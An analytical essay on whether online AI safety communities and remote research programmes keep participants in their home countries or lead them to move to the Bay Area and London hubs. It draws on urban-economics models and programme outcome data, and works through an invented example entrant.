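# Online communities and remote programmes as routes into the AI safety hubs of the Bay Area and London

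## Online communities, remote programmes and the physical hubs

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical side includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (limiting the damage a system could do if its goals are wrong), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and evaluations (testing what a system can do and tends to do). Governance researchers work on laws, standards and institutions. Much of the paid work is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The Bay Area has OpenAI, Anthropic and, in Berkeley, a cluster of nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. London has Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A hub here means a city or region with enough AI safety employers, offices and events that people move there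 for the work.

Getting started depends much less on place. Somebody in Manila or Nairobi can read new research the day it comes out, argue with the people who wrote it, take a course and spend three months on a supervised project without leaving home. Do such people then carry on with the work where they live, or does the online stage mainly select and prepare those who later leave for Berkeley or London? The answer bears on both diversity of origin (how widely spread researchers' places of origin are) and diversity of location (how widely spread the places where they now live and work are). A field could have high diversity of origin and low diversity of location if it recruited from sixty countries but still did nearly everything in two cities.

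### Open groups and online courses

LessWrong is a public forum for long posts about reasoning and AI, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group with a public Discord server (a set of chat channels), where volunteers and staff discuss language models and work on shared projects. Participation in these communities has no fixed term. Participants read, comment, post experiments and perhaps find collaborators.

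The forums also carry recruitment notices, so people who only read them still come across programmes that would take them away from home. MATS and ERA, two in-person fellowships, posted the calls for their winter 2027 cohorts on LessWrong. AI Safety Camp, an online programme, sought project leads on the Alignment Forum for its 2024 edition.

Online courses have more structure. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, teaches free courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity to groups that go through the material together. It has offered courses monthly since 2025, and over 10,000 people have taken them, according to its *About us* page. It now also runs in-person programmes and makes grants to people who want to change careers. The organisation moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and then to San Francisco, where it put its headquarters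 in 2026. The moves suggest that its managers think it useful to be in the hubs, but they are not evidence of where its students end up.

### Remote programmes

Remote programmes admit participants for a fixed term, and participants can complete them from anywhere. Kairos, which also supports university AI safety groups, runs the largest, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). The spring 2026 round lasted from 16 February to 16 May, with more than 130 projects, and SPAR asked most participants for 5 to 20 hours a week. Each mentee works on a research project under a mentor, who may be at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research (a London organisation that evaluates AI systems), RAND or a university. Undergraduates and working professionals can apply. The round ends with a Demo Day, and SPAR advertises in *Research program for AI risks* that leading AI safety organisations attend it.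 Mentees can therefore do all their work at home and still meet potential employers.

People with an idea and some research experience propose projects to AI Safety Camp, which helps them turn the idea into a plan. They then choose their own team members from the applicants. The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, a third-party listing, gives 27 public projects, 10 hours of work a week and a closing online conference. In their fundraising pitch on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, the camp's organisers say that a remote format brings in newcomers from places such as India, who then work on neglected directions. This claim does not cover where the newcomers live afterwards.

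Apart Research, which recruits worldwide, starts smaller still, with weekend hackathons in which teams produce a short piece of research. The best teams go on to a stage called Studio, where they develop a proposal, and some of those then move on to a fellowship. Apart Research describes the weekend format as a way for people anywhere to show ability "without disrupting their careers". The fellowship seems to have moved from remote to in-person work. An older funding appeal on Manifund called the fellowships remote-first, and Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* asks for people who can do "effective remote teamwork" over several months. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a 2026 profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a full-time, in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks, listed under San Francisco and Berlin, with only the mentors remote. The two formats may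 coexist, but if the newer one has replaced the older, fellows who live elsewhere now have to travel for the last stage.

Some training takes place in person but outside the hubs. TARA, a 14-week technical course for the Asia-Pacific region, brings participants together on Saturdays in their home city and fits around a job or degree. For its second round of 2026, its organisers were considering twelve cities, including Manila, Taipei, Bangalore and Auckland, and would choose among them based on where good applicants were.

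### Resident programmes and shared offices

Resident programmes require participants to be present in a given city. The best known is probably MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which is run by an independent nonprofit of the same name. Its autumn 2026 cohort runs in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December, and the winter cohort that follows lasts twelve weeks. Each fellow carries out a research project with a mentor, whom they meet for at least an hour a week, and presents it at a symposium. Most past fellows have chosen Berkeley. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS allows remote participation case by case, depending mainly on the mentor, but strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because daily contact with the cohort and the wider field is a core part of the programme. Fellows who win a 6- to 12-month extension can work in Berkeley or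 London, or remotely if their mentor agrees.

The other resident programmes differ mostly in length and in what participants produce:

- ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in machine-learning engineering. Its ninth round runs in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, for about 30 people, who spend most of the early days programming in pairs. ARENA also has a Slack group for anyone who wants to study the same material alone.
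- LASR Labs, a project of the London organisation Arcadia Impact, lasts 13 weeks (20 July to 16 October in the summer 2026 round). LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic-style paper with a supervisor.
- ERA offers ten weeks in Cambridge, UK, on technical safety or governance, with a desk, a mentor and a research manager. C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge notice, dates the summer round from 6 July to 11 September 2026.
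- Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley in which fellows do research or engineering with senior mentors. For the stream on machine-learning research, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives September 2026 to February 2027, offers UK-based fellows desks in London and considers remote work "in rare cases". It also encourages applicants to name a referee from Constellation's own network if they can.

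Constellation, which runs Astra, is a research centre in Berkeley that belongs to the nonprofit Constellation Institute. Besides fellowships, it offers visits of three to six months to established researchers, a three-month residency for generalists, and office space for new organisations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* promises fellows access to more than 300 weekly visitors, shared daily meals and help finding a job. The London counterpart is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened its co-working space in Shoreditch in September 2023. ARENA and LASR Labs take place there. Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact have had offices in the building, and LISA says its individual researchers are affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. The two hubs also share people. The trustees of the charity behind LISA, listed in the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE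 AI LONDON LTD*, include Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the Berkeley organisation FAR.AI.

Meeting people in an office can lead to hiring them. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a small research company, values the space as "a hiring pipeline". Her first full-time research hire was an ARENA graduate she had first met in the office. This is one testimonial, so it doesn't show how often such hires happen. For working from home to be as good, a chat server would have to lead to similar meetings.

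Whether a programme requires travel depends largely on its hours. The part-time programmes run online or in the participant's own city, so someone with ten hours a week for the field can take part without travelling. Those that support full-time research usually expect people to be in Berkeley, London or Cambridge, and allow remote work only as an exception, if at all.

### From a first post to a job

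Joel, an invented but typical entrant, writes backend software in Manila. He reads LessWrong for some months, then posts an attempt to reproduce a small interpretability result. A commenter points out a bug and suggests a channel on the EleutherAI server. He also takes a BlueDot course in the evenings. So far, none of this has required him to decide where to live.

Joel first has to choose between travelling and staying at home when he wants better engineering skills. He can fly to London for ARENA, whose organisers pay for travel and housing. Or he can cover much the same curriculum at home, either through TARA, if a Manila group runs that round, or alone, with ARENA's Slack group for company. The exercises are nearly the same, but at home he would miss the lunches with ARENA's other participants. Joel has a job he doesn't want to give up yet, so he stays.

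He next joins SPAR, working ten hours a week for three months with a mentor in London while he stays in Manila. He now has a written result and somebody in the field who can vouch for him, and at the Demo Day he talks to two organisations. He could ask his mentor for part-time contract work and go on living in Manila, as many would. At this stage, online participation could most plausibly take the place of a move.

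Joel applies to MATS instead. Until now, staying home was the default, but MATS is in person by default. He can ask for a remote place if he has a reason to stay, but his mentor has to be willing. He goes to Berkeley on a visa that the programme helps him get. Twelve weeks later he wins an extension, which he could do from Manila, but he chooses London to be near his mentor. Six months after that, he takes a job with a company two desks away. He could have gone home even then if the company had offered the job remotely.

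People skip or repeat stages, and many stop partway. The sequence is still useful for seeing when people have to choose whether to move to a hub. Staying outside the hubs is easy and common early on, but gets harder at about the stage where the work becomes full-time.

### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Joel's story fits two accounts of online participation. In the first, it is a substitute for moving to a hub, and makes people less likely to move because they can do comparable work from home. In the second, it is a feeder, and makes people more likely to move by training them, showing their ability or introducing them to employers. Both can be true of different people. A parent with a mortgage in Warsaw may use SPAR to do research she would otherwise have had to relocate for, while a student on the same project uses it to get to Berkeley. The dispute is over how many people each account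 describes, and which people they are.

Organisers often describe these programmes as feeders. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Astra Fellowship*, praises the fellowship as "a pipeline for full time work in AI safety", and SPAR's organisers tell applicants that their projects will serve as a signal for future opportunities. But a programme that leads to jobs feeds the hubs only if the jobs are there. The two hypotheses make different predictions about things that could be counted.

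| What to observe | If online participation is mainly a substitute | If it is mainly a feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Where alumni live before and after | Mostly the same place, while still doing AI safety work | Scattered before, concentrated in hubs after |
| Remote jobs | Enough of them, at comparable pay and seniority, for alumni to take | Few, or mostly short contracts and junior posts |
| Experienced contributors | Still running projects from home years later | Gone to offices, with newcomers in their place |
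| People who cannot move | Carry on in the field | Stall after the last remote programme, or drop out |

No single row is conclusive on its own. Alumni who stay in their home towns are evidence of substitution only if they are still doing the work, and some may have taken SPAR, found no job and gone back to web development. Experienced people can move to Berkeley and keep posting on LessWrong, so a busy forum is weak evidence that its regulars work outside the hubs. The last row is probably the most informative, because people who cannot move show what online participation is worth when it does not lead to a hub. They are also the hardest to find, since those who drop out tend not to answer alumni surveys.

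### Sequence and cause

Suppose the first row came out strongly one way, and many alumni of remote programmes turned out to live in hubs. That would establish a sequence: online participants later move. Whether online participation caused the move is a separate matter, and depends on the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would have done without the programme or community. For any group, the effect on moving is

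effect = (share who move after taking part) − (share of the same people who would have moved anyway).

A positive number means the feeder effect dominates, and a negative one means substitution does. Suppose 30 of a programme's 100 participants live in a hub two years later. That figure alone doesn't show the programme's effect, which depends on how many would have moved without it. If 20 would have moved, the programme added ten movers. If 30 would have, it made no net difference. If 40 would have, it kept a net ten people at home, which makes it a substitute even though nearly a third of its alumni moved.

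Even if the programme's true net effect on moves to Berkeley was zero, it might have led fifteen people to move who would otherwise have stayed, and fifteen others to stay who would otherwise have moved.

The first term is likely to mislead for three reasons. People who already hope to work in Berkeley have good reason to join a remote programme, because they can do it without moving. Mentors who choose the most promising applicants will tend to choose people whom an employer would eventually have found anyway. Causation can also run the other way, when someone moves for a job and only then starts posting online because their colleagues do.

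The best available comparison would be between applicants a programme narrowly admitted and those it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be alike in ambition and close in skill. Both SPAR and AI Safety Camp select among applicants, so both groups exist. The comparison would still understate the effect somewhat, because a rejected applicant can join a different programme the next month. It isn't possible for open communities such as LessWrong and the EleutherAI server, which admit anyone who wants to join.

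## When online contact replaces moving and when it leads to it

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1990s, when cheap calls and email led some commentators to predict the end of the big city. In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) built a model in which better technology can weaken cities or strengthen them. In the model, people who need to meet often save on travel by living in the same city. When distant contact gets cheaper, some of them talk electronically instead of meeting, so they have less reason to live near each other. But people also make more contacts, and many of the new contacts lead to meetings.

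Online contact can increase the number of working relationships that need meetings in person, even when it lowers the share that do. In a hypothetical example, a researcher in Nairobi has 10 working relationships with people in AI safety, and 60% of them, or 6, need meetings in person. She then joins a forum and a remote programme, and now has 30 relationships. Video calls work well enough that only 30% of these, or 9, need meetings in person. If she had only doubled her relationships, to 20, the number needing meetings would have stayed at 6.

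Someone whose nine new contacts live in nine cities will do better to see them at a conference once a year, but if seven of them live in Berkeley, she might save a lot of flying by living there too. Whether more meetings lead to more moves therefore depends on where the new contacts live, and many mentors in remote programmes work for organisations in the hubs.

### Why better calls can mean more meetings

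It may seem odd that an improvement in calls could ever increase travel. Cuberes (2013), in *Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?*, sets out how it happens in Gaspar and Glaeser's model. A person can work alone or try a joint project with someone else. Only after starting does she learn how good the match is. She then decides whether to go on, how much effort to put in, and whether to do it electronically or in person. If the pair spend t hours on it, the amount of useful contact is

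electronic contact = E × t

contact in person = F × (t − s), once t is greater than s

Here s is the time it takes to set up a meeting, and E and F are the useful contact per hour by phone and in person. Gaspar and Glaeser assume that F is larger than E, because people get more out of an hour together than an hour on the phone. If calls were as good as meeting in person, nobody in the model would travel.

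If E = 1, F = 2 and s = 5, ten hours produce 10 units of contact either way, so people call for anything shorter and meet for anything longer. If calls improve to E = 1.5, the two methods produce equal contact only at 20 hours, when each gives 30 units. Every relationship that takes between 10 and 20 hours then switches from meetings to calls, which is the substitution effect.

Better calls also have the opposite effect, because they raise the expected value of a joint project and so lead people to start projects they wouldn't have tried before. A few of these additional matches turn out to be excellent, and an excellent match justifies enough hours to make the trip worthwhile. Cuberes describes the net effect on face-to-face time as ambiguous. It depends, among other things, on how readily people start new projects when the benefits rise and on how far the threshold for meeting shifts.

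Living in a hub mostly lowers s, the setup needed to meet in person. Somebody in Manila has to take a long flight to meet in Berkeley, while somebody in the same building only has to walk down the corridor. With s = 1 and the improved calls, meeting in person is better for anything over 4 hours. Residents can therefore meet about small things that wouldn't justify a flight, such as a half-formed idea or a bug.

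Gaspar and Glaeser also modelled learning, and found that interactive communication, which includes telephone calls, works better than other forms when ideas are complicated. By this reasoning, a weekly video call with a SPAR mentor is more like talking in an office than reading a forum, and someone who only reads LessWrong misses more than someone who also has a person to call.

Other economists have reached different results with different models. In the model in *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007), better telecommunications spread economic activity more evenly across cities. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle the direction of the effect, and tests of it come from other fields.

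### Trust, screening and the case for visits

Storper and Venables (2004), in *Buzz*, give four reasons why people go on meeting when they could write or call. Face-to-face contact is an efficient way to communicate. It can help with incentive problems when one partner can't fully check whether the other is doing their share. It helps people learn and become part of a group, and it motivates them. Storper and Venables expect it to matter most where information is imperfect, changes quickly and is hard to write down.

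Hiring in AI safety fits that description fairly well. The head of a small interpretability team wants to know whether a stranger will be suspicious of a result that looks too good. Nobody can show that on a CV, but the team head could probably find out by sharing an office with them for a few weeks.

Travel also screens for seriousness because it takes time and money. Anyone can email a research lead in a minute, so an email is weak evidence of how serious the sender is. Someone who spends three months in Berkeley has given up something to be there. The signal is weaker when a programme pays for travel and housing, as ARENA does, though participants still give up their time. Leamer and Storper (2001), in *The Economic Geography of the Internet Age*, say that the internet allows "conversations" but not "handshakes". They expected it to disperse some work and concentrate other work, perhaps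 more strongly.

Some geographers dispute this. In *Face-to-Face, Buzz and Knowledge Bases*, Asheim, Coenen and Vang argue that such accounts exaggerate the importance of cities because they confuse deliberate exchange of complicated knowledge with buzz. Deliberate exchange happens mostly between people who formally work together, and it requires them to be in the same room. Buzz is the rumours, recommendations and trade folklore that people pick up without looking for them. It spreads best in person, they concede, but it can also spread by mailing list. They think industries based on science and engineering depend more on deliberate meetings, whereas film and publishing need both.

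If AI safety is like other sciences, this supports the substitution hypothesis considerably. A researcher in Manila can already get much of the field's gossip from forums, and could cover the need for deliberate meetings with two fortnights a year in Berkeley, without moving there. But Asheim and colleagues also say that buzz is an efficient way to find collaborators in industries organised around temporary projects, and a lot of AI safety work consists of fellowships and collaborations that last a few months. Somebody who needs a new collaborator or grant every six months has more use for lunchtime conversations in a hub than a scientist with a permanent post does.

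Trust can also grow at a distance, but more slowly. *Clusters and Knowledge* (Bathelt, Malmberg and Maskell, 2002) describes how firms build "pipelines", or channels to chosen partners far away. These partners don't start with the trust that neighbouring firms share, so they build it deliberately, taking small risks before larger ones. Remote programmes let individuals build trust in similar steps, from a hackathon weekend to three months of part-time research and then perhaps a paid contract. These steps need not lead to a move to a hub, since a mentor who has come to trust someone over video can hire them remotely if the organisation permits it.

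### Four ways online work can lead to a move

The most obvious way online contact leads to moving is through learning. A programmer who finishes a course and a supervised project has a better chance of passing a hub employer's work test. But someone who has learnt to train and inspect language models may also get a better job outside AI safety in his own city, which gives him more to give up by leaving.

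He can also build up a public record. An employer who has never met him can read his forum posts, run his code and judge the result, which is most useful to applicants without a well-known university or company behind them. But such a record probably favours successes. Bathelt and colleagues note that news of other firms' successes travels over long distances, while news of their failures tends to stay local. Individuals probably do much the same when they publish the experiment that worked and leave out the four failures that colleagues in their office would see.

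A mentor's referral can fill that gap, because the mentor has watched the person deal with the failures. Casella and Hanaki write in *Why Personal Ties Cannot Be Bought* that personal connections can be privileged channels of information and trust. A remote programme gives outsiders such a connection, which someone in Nairobi could hardly have made by writing to strangers. The connection also tends to steer them towards a particular place. A mentor at a London organisation knows best who is hiring in London, and her recommendation probably counts most with people who know her.

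The last of the four is exposure to people who have already moved. A former teammate can tell him what rent in Berkeley is like, which employers answer applications, how the visa interview went and whether she regrets going. He may discover that moving is easier than he had assumed, or it may start to seem normal. But if he learns that she is lonely and that her contract ends in June, the same exposure keeps him at home.

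Learning, a record and a referral all improve the chance of a remote job too.

### Three ways it can remove the need

Remote collaboration lets someone do research from home, but the opportunities depend partly on how many remote collaborators a team can handle. Bathelt and colleagues note that a firm can manage only so many distant links, since each takes time to set up and maintain. A research lead with eight people in the office and two remote may not want a third. The work given to remote staff may also differ from the work kept in the hub. Glaeser and Ponzetto, in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, note that information technology let American corporate leaders stay in the older cities while they managed production in cheaper places. An AI safety organisation could similarly keep the choice of research questions in Berkeley and give remote contractors well-specified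 engineering tasks. These contractors would be working in the field from home, but their work wouldn't be comparable to what they could get by moving.

Remote pay probably matters more. People without it have to fit research into evenings and weekends, and few can do comparable work in ten hours a week. Remote pay can also make staying more attractive than moving. If a Berkeley organisation paid a remote engineer two-thirds of its local salary, he might live better on that in Manila than on the full amount in California, and he would still be near his friends.

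The remaining reason to move is access to knowledge. Asheim and colleagues report that some geographers think people who share values, aims and a vocabulary can pass on even unwritten know-how over long distances. Regulars on the Alignment Forum share much of all three. The standard reply is that business travel, though expensive, grew faster than output and trade for decades, which is hard to explain if shared vocabulary is enough. Better access to knowledge from afar can also make the hub more attractive. Bathelt and colleagues expect distant links and local buzz to reinforce each other, because whatever one firm learns from afar soon reaches its neighbours. For example, people in Berkeley can discuss a good result posted from Nairobi over lunch the same day.

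### One decision, worked through

Joel, the invented programmer in Manila, is wondering whether to apply for a research job in London. He applies if

q(D − C) > A

where q is his chance of an offer, D is what he gains from working in the hub rather than at home, C is the cost of moving and A is the cost of applying. He pays A whatever happens, but D and C arise only if he gets the offer, so he multiplies them by q. The units are whatever he uses to compare money, interesting work, friends and the good he thinks he can do.

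Suppose he values the London job at 160 and his present life at 60, so D = 100. The burden of moving is 60 and that of applying is 4. The table shows him in three situations.

| Joel's situation | q | D | q(D − C) | Does he apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remote programme yet | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | No |
| After a remote programme, with no remote job in prospect | 0.2 | 100 | 8 | Yes |
| After the same programme, with good remote work available | 0.2 | 70 | 2 | No |

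At first the job would be well worth having, but his chances of getting it are too low to justify the effort of applying. The programme quadruples his chances, so he applies. In the last row, remote work has raised the value of staying from 60 to 90, so D falls to 70. He doesn't apply, because he no longer wants the job enough to justify the effort, even though his chances in London are as good as before.

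The break-even point follows from the inequality. Dividing both sides by q gives D − C > A/q, so he applies when

D > C + A/q

The right-hand side, 60 + 4/q, is 140 at q = 0.05, 80 at q = 0.2 and 64 when an offer is certain. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.2 therefore lowers the threshold by 60 points, while raising it from 0.2 to 1 lowers it by only 16. Better chances matter a lot to a beginner and much less to someone whom employers already want. For experienced people, the decision depends almost entirely on how D compares with C, that is, on how good the work at home is.

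The same arithmetic works for a whole programme. Suppose 60 of its 100 participants are newcomers like Joel, whose chances rise from 0.05 to 0.2 but who can't get remote jobs. None would have applied before, but now all of them do, and about 12 move. The other 40 are experienced and already had a chance of 0.2. Without the programme, they would all have applied and about 8 would have moved, but it finds them remote work that lowers D to 70, so they stay. The programme therefore adds about 4 movers. If it offered training but no route to remote work, it would add about 12.

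D does not have to fall as technology improves. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model of cities, better communication erodes the advantage of being close together, but it also raises the return to new ideas, because people can use them all over the world. Places that produce ideas can therefore gain on balance. Suppose remote work has raised the value of staying to 90 for Joel, but the value of the London job has also risen, from 160 to 180, because its results now reach more people. D is then 90, above the break-even of 80, so he applies after all. Glaeser made a similar argument in a Richmond Fed interview during the pandemic, saying that technology had greatly increased the returns to being smart and that people become smart by being around other smart people.

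### Partners, visas, risk and the number of jobs

Joel can decide alone, which many people can't do. If he had a partner who would have to give up a job worth 30 to them both, C would rise to 90 and the value of applying would drop from 8 to 2. A partner who already wanted to live in London would raise the value of applying.

An applicant can be refused a visa after receiving a job offer. If Joel has a 40% chance of getting a visa, his chance of taking up the job is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and his expected gain is 3.2, too little to justify applying. The same remote programme could therefore lead a British participant to move to London while an equally able Filipino with the same preferences stays at home. Actual visa costs and eligibility have to come from the job data.

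Many contracts in the field are short, and the risk of a job ending early makes applying less worthwhile. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that this happens, in which case Joel gets only 30 from the job and pays another 30 to go home. The gain from an offer is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × (30 − 60 − 30) = 15, and with q = 0.2 the application is worth 3. He stays where he is, even though the calculation assumes he is indifferent to risk. Someone with no savings would be more cautious. A resident programme that pays for a twelve-week stay reduces this risk, because participants find out whether they like the place before they give up their flat.

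The inequality's largest omission is probably competition from other applicants. It treats q as if it depended on Joel alone, but if a hub has 50 vacancies and fills them all, a programme that improves everybody's application can't raise everybody's chance of an offer. If the programme got Joel a job, someone else, perhaps a Stanford graduate, would miss out on it. The programme would then change who moves but not how many people work in the hub, increasing diversity of origin while leaving diversity of location unchanged. Employment in the hub would grow only if employers had been leaving posts empty for lack of good candidates, or if the newcomers raised money and started their own organisations.

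## What programme records show about who moves on

Joel, the programmer from Manila, would appear as a success in three programmes' figures. BlueDot could count him as a graduate who found a role, Kairos as a former SPAR mentee with a full-time job, and MATS as one of its alumni in the field. None of those figures would show that he had left the Philippines.

Most published records show whether participants went on to another programme, research or a job, but not whether they moved to another city. They can still set an upper limit on how many people a remote programme sends to the hubs, because a programme that sends few people on to anything can't be sending many to Berkeley.

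### From one fellowship to the next

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* probably draws on the largest collection of individual careers. Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job, including MATS, ERA and Apart Research's fellowship. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had also done another fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done one both before and after.

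Thirteen fellows had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Clay's table of links doesn't show which programme came first, but only 15 MATS fellows did any fellowship afterwards, so at most 15 of these 22 moves led out of MATS and at least 7 led in. Between about 3% and 10% of the MATS fellows in the set therefore came straight from one of the two remote programmes. The higher figure is probably closer, since MATS advises applicants to gain research experience in programmes like SPAR, and few people who have finished a full-time fellowship would then want a part-time one.

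Only 33 of the 218 MATS fellows (15.1%) had done any earlier fellowship, remote or resident, so on this record remote programmes can account for at most that share of MATS's intake. The figure is similarly low across all nine fellowships, which Clay takes as a sign that they mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of programmes.

The 15% is probably too low. People may leave a part-time project off their profiles. SPAR has also grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, so the earlier MATS cohorts had far fewer SPAR alumni to choose from. Clay counted only fellowships, so his data would not show a BlueDot course or two years of posting on LessWrong, and many of the other 85% may have come through online communities. He also has profiles for only about half of the 446 fellows MATS counted when it advertised its summer 2026 round.

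SPAR's link to MATS looks fairly weak per participant. SPAR had more than 300 mentees in a single round by the time Kairos advertised for its first generalist. Even if all 13 direct moves between SPAR and MATS led into MATS, they would be less than 5% of one round's mentees, and there have been several rounds. Clay also found 13 direct moves between ERA and the fellowship run by GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance. At most eight of these can have led into ERA, because only eight ERA fellows had done a fellowship before. So at least five of ERA's 84 fellows, or 6%, went on to GovAI. The missing MATS profiles could change this comparison somewhat.

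| Fellowship | Format | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | In person by default | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| ERA | In person, in Cambridge | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Apart Research | Probably mostly remote at the time | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |

ERA's fellows are slightly more likely than Apart's to do another fellowship, though with 9 people in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could explain the gap. If people used remote fellowships to prepare for resident ones and then stopped, Apart's fellows should be the most likely to do another. How advanced a programme is seems to matter more than where it takes place. However, some of Apart's fellows in the set may not have been remote.

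Doing another fellowship needn't involve a move, either. Five of the direct links in Clay's dataset are between Apart and SPAR, and someone could do both without leaving Nairobi. A MATS fellow with no later fellowship may have gone to work at Anthropic or returned to an old job, and some people in the dataset were still fellows when Clay looked them up, so a low onward rate doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped working on AI safety. The rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665, so a few people presumably appear twice.

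### Starting research after a remote camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to estimate how many new researchers the camp had produced. Arb did a before-and-after comparison of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and took place long enough ago for participants' later work to show.

Arb found 21 people (20.8%) who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing after it, not counting the camp project or anything that followed directly from it. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have published such work anyway. That left eight people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

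A survey of all the camps gave a wider range. Of the 249 participants, 24 replied, and four of them called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. That is 16.7% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if none of the others had a similar experience. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer surveys, so Arb considered the 7.9% figure more reasonable and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

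Even if Arb classified everyone correctly, 8 out of 101 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The classification is the larger problem. Arb went from 21 to 8 by using people's earlier experience to guess what they would have done without the camp, and that guess can be wrong in both directions. This method would count a determined programmer with no research record who might have become a safety researcher anyway, and would exclude a physicist who had published in a related field but would never have thought about AI safety without the camp. Arb acknowledges that the camp draws on people who are already interested.

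Arb also has a conflict of interest beyond the commission, since it names its own co-founder, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher produced by the camp. But the published method makes the estimate easier to check, and Arb includes the unflattering 1.6%.

A count for another programme was close to Arb's. In 2022, the team that soon became BlueDot offered places on an AI alignment course to 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 the team searched for everyone online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working on it more or less full-time. But 85 of the 105 newcomers among them had already written in their applications that they wanted to do so. The other 20, about 6% of the 342, had not, and the team believed that most of these would not have entered the field without the course.

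In both cases, most of those who entered the field seem to have been heading there already. The people who ran the course made one estimate and a consultancy they had hired made the other, so neither had much reason to be harsh. They still put the net effect at only 5–10%, so a much larger one is unlikely. The courses may have helped those already heading into the field get there sooner, as the 2022 team thought.

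Arb's count of publications doesn't show where the eight did their work, but the alumni Arb names give a partial idea of where such people end up. When Arb wrote, Fabien Roger was at Redwood Research in Berkeley, Michael Pokorny at OpenAI in the Bay Area, and Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research in London. Alex Mallen was at EleutherAI, which does much of its work over Discord, and Leech was doing a doctorate at Bristol.

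Three of the five therefore worked for employers in the hubs, though they may not have lived there. Arb picked the five as typical or unusually successful cases, so they are not a random sample, and they may have changed jobs since. Only Roger and Mallen are certain to have come from the online camps, because Leech and Bushnaq were among the survey respondents, who came from every edition. Pokorny had been a software engineer at Google, and Arb thinks the camp played a smaller part in his career.

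The survey does suggest that camps lead to lasting contacts, which is the first step in Gaspar and Glaeser's argument that communicating at a distance can lead to more meetings in person. The median respondent had been in touch with five people from the camp afterwards. Two had started safety collaborations with people they met there, on subjects unrelated to their camp project.

### Full-time jobs after SPAR and BlueDot

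Demand for remote places has grown quickly. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos (2026), which expected to accept well over 500 mentees, or slightly more than one for every twelve applications. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. Unless the number of jobs grows as fast as the number of applications, a smaller share of applicants will get one, even if SPAR trains its mentees as well as before.

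Kairos also found around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after any of its programmes. An AI agent searched for everyone in Kairos's historical data. Staff then checked each result and decided whether the employer was focused enough on AI safety or policy to count. Kairos calls the number conservative.

Kairos did not publish a total number of participants to compare with the 80. But it trained over 600 people in its first year alone, so the 80 are at most about 13% of all participants, and each later round lowers that maximum share. Recent participants have had little time to find work, and many others are still students. The 80 also come from all of Kairos's programmes, which besides SPAR include Pathfinder, which funds and mentors the organisers of university groups, and the Global Challenges Project, a series of in-person workshops. Kairos gives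 no separate figure for SPAR, the only one of these programmes that tests the effect of remote research.

The definition probably favours the hubs as well. The substitution hypothesis describes people such as a former mentee who works from home on a research grant, or who studies AI safety for a doctorate in her own country. She may not have a full-time role at a core organisation, so a search for staff of established organisations could easily miss her.

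Kairos, whose largest programme is remote, now believes that short in-person workshops are the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to switch to it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people each. It gives no figures comparing workshops with remote projects, so this is the judgement of experienced organisers, who are also hiring a team to run more workshops. If they are right, remote programmes find and train people, but many of those people then need to meet others in person before they commit. A workshop takes a few days and doesn't require anyone to relocate.

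BlueDot Impact publishes a higher rate, which is much harder to interpret. It claims on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role there or explain how it counted them. It also says on that page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well.

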